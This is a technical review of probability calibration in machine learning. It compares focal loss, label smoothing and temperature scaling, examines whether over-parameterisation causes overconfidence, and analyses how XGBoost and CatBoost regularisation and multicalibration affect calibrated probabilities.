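With $\gamma = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, the gradient under focal loss is about 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy. The loss on a training example still has its minimum at $p = 1$, so the logits have no upper limit, but the gradient does little to increase them once the network is fairly confident. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the last-layer weights were smaller under cross-entropy than under focal loss at first, but became larger between epochs 150 and 250, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

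The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so training on it provides another test. With two classes and a large margin, its gradient is proportional to $e^{-2m}$ rather than $e^{-m}$, so by the argument above the margins grow only half as fast. Mukhoti and colleagues compared all four losses. The table shows their ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, for ResNet-50 on images and a smaller network on film reviews. They chose each temperature to minimise ECE on held-out data.

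| Data | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Label smoothing (0.05) | Focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 6.5 → 3.6 | 7.8 → 4.0 | 5.1 → 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 3.0 → 1.7 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3 → 5.5 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 15.2 → 6.5 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| Film reviews | 7.4 → 2.6 | 9.0 → 2.8 | 4.8 → 4.1 | 16.1 → 1.8 |

Before scaling, all nine image networks in the study, including the three in the table, had a lower ECE when trained on the Brier score than on cross-entropy. The true probabilities minimize both losses in expectation, so the difference must come from how the losses behave on a finite training set. This supports the logit-growth explanation, although the film reviews are an exception.

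The table also shows two cases of strong underconfidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best temperature was 1.4 for cross-entropy but 0.7 for label smoothing, so smoothing replaced overconfidence with underconfidence of almost the same size. On the film reviews, focal loss had a best temperature of 0.5 and, before scaling, more than twice the ECE of cross-entropy.

Like label smoothing, focal loss can cause underconfidence even with unlimited data, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If 80% of the cases in a group are positive, the prediction with the lowest expected focal loss at $\gamma = 3$ is about 0.59.

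*Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods as penalties that pull the gaps between the largest logit and the others towards zero. A network that fully satisfied such a penalty would give every class the same probability. The paper also discusses an alternative that penalises only gaps above a fixed size, which limits the logits without pulling the smaller gaps towards zero.

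Mixup blends the labels as well as the images. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the log loss is lowest when the network gives those probabilities, which requires the cat's logit to be only 0.85 above the dog's. If the blended image kept the label "cat", the loss would again keep falling as the gap between the logits grew. *Calibration in Deep Learning* finds that blending the images alone doesn't improve calibration, which is what the logit explanation predicts.

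### Do these gains survive recalibration?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on newsgroup posts. Because they chose the strength of label smoothing and focal loss by the ECE on the test data, the comparison favours these methods over cross-entropy. The table shows the ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

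| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before scaling. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than label smoothing on every dataset, although the difference on CIFAR-100 was negligible. A third method, which penalises large logits directly, had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after scaling only on the newsgroup posts.

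Other studies support this result for label smoothing. Mukhoti and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, networks trained with cross-entropy had a lower ECE than networks trained with label smoothing for all eleven combinations of network and dataset. Minderer and colleagues found the same for EfficientNet-B4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these methods erase information about which examples are hard. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, and took a late epoch as a sign that the image was hard. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range, and easy and hard images remained partly distinguishable. Label smoothing squeezed these logits into a narrow range in which easy and hard images overlapped. Temperature scaling can stretch this range but can't separate the images again.

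Müller and colleagues found a related loss of information. With label smoothing, training images of the same class formed tight clusters, which hid how much each image resembled other classes. Their smoothed translation model was well calibrated, but its log loss was worse than the unsmoothed model's at every temperature they applied to the unsmoothed model, so it seems to have had a higher refinement error. A higher refinement error can matter to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues report in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting wrong predictions.

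The evidence on focal loss is mixed. With $\gamma = 3$, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after scaling in eight of the eleven combinations that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, but Wang and colleagues found it worse on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, focal loss ended with an ECE of about 2% in both studies, while cross-entropy ended with 1.35% for Wang's ResNet-32 and 3.4% for Mukhoti's ResNet-50. Depth doesn't seem to be the reason, because Wang and colleagues report similar results with a 110-layer ResNet. Focal loss also reduced accuracy in their study, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100, but not in that of Mukhoti and colleagues, so the details of training probably matter. The question remains open for mixup, which Wang and colleagues did not include.

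They tested an inverse focal loss, which works in the opposite direction. It multiplies the log loss by $(1+p)^{\gamma}$, which strengthens the push on examples the network already classifies confidently. In most cases this made the networks more overconfident than cross-entropy did. After temperature scaling, however, these networks were better calibrated than the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not on the house numbers.

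## Is over-parameterisation the cause of overconfidence?

An over-parameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Many researchers blame this for the overconfidence of deep networks. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), for example, repeats the common view that small models tend to be calibrated and larger ones poorly calibrated. The argument has three premises:

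1. A large network can fit every training label.
2. Once it has done so, higher confidence still lowers its training loss, so training pushes its confidence towards 100%.
3. Its accuracy on new examples doesn't rise to match.

All three premises depend on more than the number of parameters. Whether a network can fit every label also depends on how many different examples it trains on. Its logits keep growing only if nothing in the loss stops them, and some large image networks are underconfident. Accuracy on new examples also depends on the amount of data and how noisy the labels are. Even where all three hold, they describe only one way for a model to become overconfident, and a model with few parameters may become overconfident in another way.

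### Logistic regression with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the correct form and far more training examples than weights. They made four assumptions:

- The $d$ features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.
- The probability of class 1 is exactly $\sigma(w_\star^\top x)$ for some true weights $w_\star$.
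- The fitted weights minimise log loss on $n$ examples, with no penalty on large weights.
- Both $n$ and $d$ are very large, and $d/n$ is small.

Under these assumptions, for every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1,

$$p - P(Y=1 \mid \hat f(X)=p) \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

The constant $C_p$ is always positive, so the error is always toward overconfidence. Doubling the number of examples halves the error.

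The cause is noise in the fitted weights. With limited data, each fitted weight has a small error. Together, these errors are mostly perpendicular to the true weight vector, so they make the fitted vector longer. The longer vector gives larger logits on new inputs, but the extra size contains no information about the class.

If the true weight vector has length 1, about two thirds of the true probabilities lie between 0.27 and 0.73. With 20 training examples per feature ($d/n = 0.05$), the formulas of Bai and colleagues then give a fitted vector with a length of about 1.05 in the true direction and 0.49 in unrelated directions. Its total length is $\sqrt{1.05^2 + 0.49^2} \approx 1.16$, which is 16% too long.

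A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. The true logits of the inputs that receive this prediction average 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.42. A logit of 1.71 corresponds to a probability of 0.85. Averaging over the spread lowers this to 0.84, because the sigmoid flattens as it rises, so a logit below the mean lowers the probability more than a logit equally far above the mean raises it. The model is therefore overconfident by about six percentage points. With 100 examples per feature, the error is about 1.3 points.

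Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the theory almost exactly. Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to five classes of CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, so a model of the wrong form can't be the only cause. But this model has about 15,000 weights, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations about what happens when data is plentiful.

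The direction of the error also depends on the function that turns scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues proved that overconfidence occurs at every level above 0.5 if this function is symmetric and its slope never increases for positive scores, as with the sigmoid. They then constructed a function for which the model is sometimes underconfident:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

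with a value of 0 below this range and 1 above it. Its curve is nearly flat at zero and gets steeper until $z = \pi$. Where the curve is getting steeper, averaging over uncertain scores raises the probability instead of lowering it. If this function generates the labels and the model uses it with a matching loss, the model is underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51 in the simulations. No function of this kind can make the model underconfident at every level, because any curve that levels off at 1 must flatten somewhere.

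### Regularisation and the number of features

The theorem covers only models without regularisation. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, analysed logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. As the penalty grows, the model goes from overconfident to underconfident, although the number of weights stays the same.

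Without a penalty, overconfidence depends on whether the training data is separable. In one noisy setting, the data was separable below about 2.4 examples per feature. When the data is separable, the weights grow without limit, and class 1 occurs only half the time among inputs with a predicted probability of 0.75. Above that threshold, overconfidence falls as data is added, but it levels off at about 0.001 instead of zero because the labels came from a slightly different curve from the sigmoid.

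Choosing the penalty by validation loss usually left the model less overconfident than choosing it by validation error, but with many examples and noisy labels, choosing by validation error left it less overconfident. With few examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest validation loss made the model slightly underconfident.

Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so these results can't separate the effect of having many parameters from that of having many features. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated these effects with a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. They kept two training examples per input feature and varied the number of trained weights.

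With almost no penalty, overconfidence was worst when the network had just enough weights to separate the training data, and adding more weights beyond that improved calibration. When the penalty was chosen by error rate, the network was overconfident at every size, and overconfidence still peaked near the same point. Choosing the penalty by log loss gave better calibration, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew. Temperature scaling removed the peak and left a calibration error of around 0.1 percentage points. In this model, a larger network can therefore be better calibrated than a smaller one trained on the same data. However, the model's first layer is random and is not trained, unlike the layers of a real deep network.

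*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) explains why such a simple correction can work. For a linear classifier with normally distributed features, the right correction depends on the angle between the fitted and true weights. In the case with 20 examples per feature, this angle is about 25 degrees. If the fitted vector were only shrunk back to length 1, class 1 would still occur only 87% of the time at a prediction of 0.9, so the logits must shrink further to account for the error in direction.

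Platt scaling shrinks the fitted logit by the right amount if the held-out set is large enough. Li and Sur proved this for a curve that closely resembles the sigmoid, and showed that no other function of the fitted logit gives better probabilities. They demonstrated the method with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features, so the correction also works when a model has more weights than examples.

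### The same network with reused and fresh images

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested the role of data in deep networks by training two copies of a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks. The images came from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. One network saw the same 10,000 images 100 times, while the other saw a million different images once each. Carrell and colleagues call the first network over-parameterised and the second under-parameterised, although both have the same number of parameters.

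During the first 1,000 training steps, the network with reused images was well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. It then began to fit its training images more closely, and its test ECE rose. By step 4,032, its training error and training ECE were near zero, while its test ECE was close to its test error, meaning that it assigned almost full confidence to nearly every answer. The test ECE of the network with fresh images stayed at or below about 0.05. Since the two networks were the same size, parameter count alone can't explain the difference in calibration.

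To explain this, Carrell and colleagues split the test error in calibration into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|.$$

The second part is the calibration generalisation gap. In their experiments, training ECE was close to zero for networks trained on cross-entropy, even for those that still made many training errors. The calibration gap was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between the test and training error rates. Together, these two findings give a rough limit:

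$$\text{test ECE} \lesssim \text{test error} - \text{training error}.$$

A network with 2% training error and 10% test error should have a test ECE of at most about 0.08, the difference between the two error rates. This bound held throughout training for six kinds of network, including ResNets, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, and on a ten-class task with 25,000 images.

This limit has been observed but not proved. It is also only a maximum, so a network with a large generalisation gap may still be well calibrated. It doesn't apply to label smoothing, which can make a network underconfident even on its training images.

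The experiments used no data augmentation and little or no weight decay, which made it easy for the networks to memorise reused images. Carrell and colleagues suggest that augmentation, regularisation, more data and smaller networks all improve calibration by narrowing the generalisation gap. If they are right, using a small network is only one of several ways to avoid overconfidence.

### When training leaves no easy improvement

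Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, offer a reason why training ECE should be low. They consider simple adjustments to a trained model's output, which replace each prediction $f$ with $f + \eta(f)$, where $\eta$ has a slope of at most 1 in either direction. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in the Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure calibration by the smooth calibration error,

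$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ has the same limit on its slope and takes values between −1 and 1. This error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, and it is never larger than the two-class ECE without bins. The two quantities are closely tied:

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{post-processing gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

A model is well calibrated if no simple adjustment to its predictions would lower its loss by much. For example, if no such adjustment can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the logits.

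Whether training can find such improvements depends on the kind of model. A decision tree can make any adjustment by changing the values in its leaves. A deep network can make a simple adjustment with a few extra layers. Logistic regression can change only the weights and offset of a linear score, so it can be badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and one feature. The feature is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in class 0 and between −1 and 3 in class 1, so the true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best logistic regression has a slope of about 1.45. It predicts 0.79 at 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.83 at 1.1, where the true probability is 1. This model has only two parameters, but it is strongly overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 1.1. A larger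 model could fit the steps and avoid both errors.

Extra capacity can improve calibration or harm it, depending on whether a lower training loss also means a lower loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues argue that older image networks trained on small datasets until they fitted every label, so their training loss was a poor predictor of their test loss. When a network trains on so much data that it rarely sees an example twice, the two losses are nearly the same. Training should then remove easily corrected errors in confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues argue for base language models.

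Błasiok and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an idealised form of training, which minimises the expected Brier score plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. If making any simple adjustment to the model adds at most 1 unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. It is an open question whether ordinary network training behaves like this, and they describe their account of it as informal.

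Two earlier findings seem to conflict with this explanation. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent benefit from pretraining on more images, but they compared ECE after temperature scaling, which may have removed the difference. Recent large networks such as ConvNeXt are underconfident, and temperature scaling improves them, so training missed an easy improvement. Their underconfidence plausibly comes from training on soft labels, which would explain the missed improvement.

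### Changing only the number of parameters

In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, five at each of 18 sizes. The networks came from two families, ScaleCNN, which is a plain convolutional network, and MobileNetV2, which is designed for devices with little computing power. Within each family, they varied the size by changing only the width of the layers, and kept the data and training settings the same. The table shows some of the results.

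| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| ScaleCNN | 175,000 | 62.9% | 0.059 |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| ScaleCNN | 2.7 million | 73.8% | 0.102 |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 0.053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
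| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

Over most of the range, larger networks were worse calibrated, as in Guo and colleagues' width experiment. The clearest case is the last increase in MobileNetV2's size, where ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.072 while accuracy hardly changed.

Alnemari and colleagues warn that the smallest network's low ECE (0.013) mainly reflects a match between its average confidence (42.5%) and its overall accuracy (41.7%). This caveat seems too strong. They computed ECE in 15 bins, and the network's predictions covered several of them, since its average confidence was 57% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A match in the overall averages alone would not produce an ECE that low.

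The ECE of ScaleCNN fell above 1.2 million parameters. Its average confidence was 83% at that size, and about the same in the largest network if that network was overconfident at every confidence level. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points between the two sizes, which closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The rise and fall in ECE resembles the peak in the random-feature model, as one would expect if calibration is worst where a network can only just fit its training data. But MobileNetV2 showed no such fall, even with almost 400 parameters per training image.

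The two families also differed at similar sizes. With about 200,000 parameters, ScaleCNN had almost four times the ECE of MobileNetV2, and with about 2.5 million it had almost twice the ECE. Parameter count and training data are therefore not enough to predict a network's calibration error.

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) measured a similar pattern within a single network that can answer at any of eight depths. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.1% at the first exit to 74.9% at the last, while ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.139. The later exits use more layers but are also more accurate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters either.

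In much larger models, increasing size does not consistently improve or worsen calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models with 2 billion to more than 30 billion parameters that answer questions about medical images. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. The models were strongly overconfident at every size.

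With data and regularisation held fixed, adding parameters tends to make small image networks more overconfident, at least until they can fit most of their training labels. Beyond that point, the evidence doesn't support a general rule. The reused-image experiment also shows that networks of the same size can be either well calibrated or almost fully confident in their wrong predictions, so over-parameterisation is better understood as a relation between a network and its training data than as a property of large networks.

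## What keeps modern boosted trees calibrated, and when does it fail?

Boosting adds parameters as it trains. A thousand trees with 64 leaves each have 64,000 adjustable values, enough to fit every label in most tabular datasets. Modern programs normally train on log loss, and when Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana boosted full trees on log loss, the probabilities came out too close to 0 and 1. But modern programs also limit how far each tree can move the logits, which could explain why boosted trees are now often better calibrated. Experiments have tested only some of these limits.

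### One round of boosting on log loss

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive the update that their program uses. Each round starts with a probability $p_i$ for every training row. From this and the label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1, the program computes a gradient and a curvature:

$$g_i = p_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i).$$

The gradient is the slope of the row's log loss with respect to its logit, and the curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. The curvature is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

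Suppose a leaf adds $w$ to the logit of every row in it. If $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the gradients and curvatures in the leaf, the loss changes by approximately

$$Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of a penalty on large leaf values. This is lowest at

$$w = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}.$$

The program multiplies $w$ by the learning rate, adds the result to the logits and starts the next round.

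Suppose a leaf has 20 rows, all positive, and the model uses $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1. If the model currently gives each row a probability of 0.5, then $G = -10$ and $H = 5$. The leaf value is 10/6 = 1.67, so the logit rises by 0.167. If the current probability is 0.99, then $G = -0.2$ and $H = 0.198$. The leaf value is 0.2/1.198 = 0.167, so the logit rises by only 0.017.

Without the penalty, the leaf value at 0.99 would be 0.2/0.198 = 1.01, six times as large. The gradient and the curvature both shrink as the model becomes confident, but for a leaf of positive rows that share a probability $p$, their ratio is $1/p$, which never falls below 1. The penalty stays the same size while $H$ shrinks, so the penalized leaf value approaches zero.

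The difference grows over many rounds. The table shows what happens if the probability starts at 0.5 and every tree puts the same 20 rows in a leaf of their own.

| Rounds | Logit with $\lambda = 1$ | Probability | Logit with $\lambda = 0$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.992 | 10.7 | 0.99998 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.9995 | 100.7 | 1 to 43 decimal places |

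Without the penalty, the logit eventually rises by about 0.1 per round, similar to the roughly linear growth that Mease and colleagues measured in AdaBoost's scores. With the penalty $\lambda$, the logit of $n$ positive rows after $t$ rounds at learning rate $\eta$ is roughly $\ln(\eta n t/\lambda)$. Soudry and colleagues proved the same logarithmic growth for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. The penalty therefore slows the logit's growth without stopping it, and doubling $\lambda$ lowers the logit after many rounds by only about 0.7.

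### Limits on new leaves

XGBoost also restricts which leaves a tree may create. The minimum child weight is the smallest total curvature $H$ that a leaf may have. With a minimum of 1, a split cannot put 20 positive rows in a leaf of their own once

$$20\,p(1-p) < 1,$$

which happens when $p$ passes about 0.947. In the example in the table, this would take about 32 rounds. For 100 rows, the limit is about 0.990.

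When $p$ is close to 1, the total curvature is roughly the number of negative rows the model expects in the leaf. A minimum of 1 therefore stops a tree from raising a group's probability separately once the model expects fewer than about one negative row in it. This limit is sensible because, if every true frequency was equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after 20 positive rows and no negative ones is only 21/22, or about 0.955.

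The limit doesn't cap confidence, because the predicted probabilities for the 20 rows can still rise when those rows share a leaf with others. A leaf with 10,000 positive rows can also reach a probability of about 0.9999 before it hits the limit.

Confident rows also have little influence on where a tree splits. Chen and Guestrin score a split by how much it lowers the loss, and a leaf contributes

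$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

to this score. The leaf of 20 positive rows contributes 8.3 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.017 at 0.99. A tree with a limited number of leaves will usually find better uses for its splits. An optional threshold, called gamma, rejects any split that lowers the loss by less than a chosen amount.

### Default settings

The table gives some default settings from XGBoost's documentation, CatBoost's *Common parameters* and R reference, and a copy of CatBoost's Python documentation in JuliaHub's *Python Wrapper*.

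| Setting | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.3 | chosen automatically for log loss |
| Maximum depth | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty $\lambda$ on leaf values | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum child weight | 1 | – |
| Share of rows used per tree | all | – |
| Share of columns used per tree | all | – |
| Number of trees | – | 1,000 |

A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, far fewer than a full tree on a large table, but it can still represent interactions between six features. In Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's experiments, even trees with two levels of splits were complex enough to make the logistic correction less effective than Platt scaling. So limited depth is unlikely to be the whole reason modern boosted trees do better.

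The defaults also differ enough to affect the probabilities. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 in the leaf-value formula lowers the value of the example leaf at $p = 0.99$ from 0.167 to 0.063. But XGBoost's default learning rate of 0.3 makes every step three times as large as in the example.

Many users also train each tree on a random sample of the rows or columns, though XGBoost does neither by default. If a few rows happen to have mostly positive labels, trees trained without some of those rows are less likely to isolate them. Chen and Guestrin write that column sampling prevents overfitting better than row sampling, but they base this on user feedback rather than an experiment.

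Early stopping can limit the number of boosting rounds. For classification, XGBoost measures log loss on the validation data by default, but as with neural networks, the round with the lowest log loss isn't necessarily the best calibrated.

The arithmetic shows that $\lambda$ and the minimum child weight can restrain the logits, but not how much they improve calibration on real data. Finding that out would take an experiment that varies each setting separately and measures calibration error. Chen and Guestrin introduce the penalty and the sampling as protection against overfitting in general.

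### CatBoost's ordered boosting

*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) identifies a problem that a penalty on leaf values doesn't remove. Ordinary boosting computes a row's gradient with a model that has already used that row's label. The remaining error therefore looks smaller on the training row than it would on a new row with the same features. Each later tree learns from these distorted errors, and the paper calls the result prediction shift.

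They prove that it occurs in a small regression problem with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is exactly $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$. Boosting fits two one-split trees by squared error with a learning rate of 1, and the first tree splits on $x_1$. With a fresh sample of $n$ rows for each tree, the average model is correct except for a term that shrinks exponentially with $n$. If both trees use the same sample, the average model is

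$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 - \frac{c_2}{n-1}\left(x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

again apart from an exponentially small term. The second tree learns too small an effect of $x_2$, by 5% with 21 rows and by 0.1% with 1,001 rows. The first tree's averages already contain some of the effect of $x_2$ on the training rows, so the second tree finds less left to correct.

In this example the bias makes the predictions less extreme, so the theorem doesn't show that prediction shift causes overconfidence. Prediction shift could plausibly cause it when labels are noisy. If the trees have partly memorised a row's label, the row's gradient is close to zero, and nothing in the training data shows that the model is too confident about similar rows.

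Ordered boosting avoids this by computing each row's error with a model that has not used the row:

1. Put the training rows in a random order.
2. Maintain a series of models, the first trained on one row, the second on the first two rows, and so on.
3. Compute the error on each row with the model trained only on the rows before it.

The error on the hundredth row, for example, comes from a model trained on the first 99. If that model is overconfident, its mistakes produce large gradients, and the next tree can correct them. Keeping a separate model for every row would be too slow, so CatBoost uses a more efficient version. It also has a "Plain" mode that uses ordinary boosting.

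CatBoost applies the same ordering to categorical features, such as a postcode or a user ID. A common way to turn a category into a number is to use the average label of the training rows in that category, smoothed towards the overall average. This can leak the labels. Suppose every row has its own user ID, the labels are coin flips, and the smoothing adds one imaginary row with a label of 0.5. Every positive training row then gets the value 0.75 and every negative one gets 0.25. A single split classifies the training data perfectly, and further rounds make the model almost certain. New users all get the value 0.5, so they fall on the same side of the split and get the same near-certain prediction, which is right half the time.

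A category's average label still leaks a row's own label when that row is left out of the average. If 100 rows share a category and 50 are positive, the average is 49/99 for each positive row and 50/99 for each negative row, so one split between those values separates the classes. CatBoost instead averages only over rows that come earlier in a random order. Encoding categories by their average label before running another boosting program risks the same leak.

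Ordered boosting may have contributed to CatBoost's good results in the study by Manokhin and Grønhaug, but that study compared complete programs, which differ in several other ways. Comparing the calibration of CatBoost's Ordered and Plain modes, with all other settings fixed, would be a better test.

### Leaf averages and multicalibration

Boosting on log loss also tends to make average predictions correct within leaves. Consider a leaf without a penalty, and choose its value to minimise the log loss exactly. At the minimum the gradients in the leaf sum to zero:

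$$\sum_{i \in \text{leaf}} (p_i - y_i) = 0.$$

The average prediction in the leaf therefore equals the share of its training rows that are positive. If 14 of 20 rows are positive, the average prediction is 0.7.

A real update only moves towards this value. If all 20 predictions start at 0.5, the exact solution raises the logit by 0.85. The formula with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.67, and a learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to 0.067, for a new prediction of 0.517. Over many rounds, boosting removes most of the remaining difference. Once no tree of the permitted size can lower the training loss, average predictions match average outcomes in every region that could be a leaf of such a tree.

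This isn't the same as calibration, which concerns rows with the same prediction rather than rows in the same region. Take two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of each other. Class 1 has a probability of 0.9 if both are 1, and 0.1 otherwise. Boosted one-split trees can only add up separate effects of the two features. With unlimited data they end up with these predictions:

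| Features | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| one 0, one 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| both 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The average prediction is exactly right for each value of either feature. If the first feature is 0, for instance, the average of 0.01 and 0.19 is 0.10. Yet all three predictions are miscalibrated. Trees with two levels of splits could correct them.

A stronger condition, called multicalibration, requires calibration within many groups at once. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, define it through a collection of functions $h$, each of which may pick out a group of inputs. A model $f$ is multicalibrated if

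$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,(Y-v) \mid f(X)=v\bigr] = 0$$

for every function $h$ in the collection and every prediction $v$. If $h$ is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, this means that predictions are calibrated among people over 60. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the idea to other losses, including log loss, by requiring that the gradients have almost no correlation with any function in the collection. There the functions may depend on the model's prediction as well as on the features.

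Ordinary boosting searches for trees that correlate with the gradients, so it already corrects some miscalibration. But its trees split on the features, not on the current prediction, so boosting doesn't directly test for errors among rows with the same prediction.

Globus-Harris and colleagues propose a method that does. It rounds the predictions to a fixed set of values, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. In each round it takes all the rows with the same prediction, fits a new tree to their outcomes alone, and replaces their old prediction with the tree's output. The process stops when these replacements no longer reduce the squared error. They prove that a model is multicalibrated exactly when no function in the collection has a lower squared error than the model on the rows that share a prediction. (The collection must include every rescaled and shifted version of its functions, which regression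 trees satisfy.)

They compared this method with ordinary gradient boosting on 500,000 US census records, keeping a fifth for testing. The task was to predict income, capped at $100,000 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. With one-split trees, the new method had a lower squared error over 100 rounds and a much lower calibration error. With deeper trees, ordinary boosting had the lower squared error but still didn't minimise calibration error, while the new method overfitted more.

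Income is a quantity rather than a class, so this isn't direct evidence about classifiers, but it shows that boosting can leave calibration error even with 400,000 training rows. The link between boosting and multicalibration is a reason to expect good average predictions in many regions, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities.

### Why this holds only on the training data

A leaf is fitted to the average outcome of its training rows, which were grouped together because their labels stood out. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a tree can be split to isolate any of 50 separate groups of 20 rows. There is a 65% chance that at least one group has 15 or more positives. A leaf fitted to such a group would predict at least 0.75, while the true frequency is 0.5. Smaller leaves and more possible splits make the bias worse.

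Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, give the calibration error of boosted trees a limit with separate terms for training error and generalisation. They use the smooth calibration error that Błasiok and colleagues studied. If the trees are at least as deep as the number of features, the error on the training data at the best of $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $T+2$. For new data, they add terms that shrink as the number of training rows $n$ grows. Apart from a constant, the largest of these for deep trees is

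$$\sqrt{\frac{2^m\left((\ln 2n)^5 + \ln d\right)}{n}},$$

where $m$ is the depth and $d$ is the number of features.

This guarantee is of little use for boosted trees in practice. With 30 features, it requires trees of depth 30, and the term is small only with far more than $2^{30}$ (about a billion) rows. The theorem is also limited to a variant of boosting that averages its trees, so if no leaf value is larger than 2, no logit can exceed 2 and no probability can exceed about 0.88. XGBoost adds its trees, so its logits can exceed the largest leaf value.

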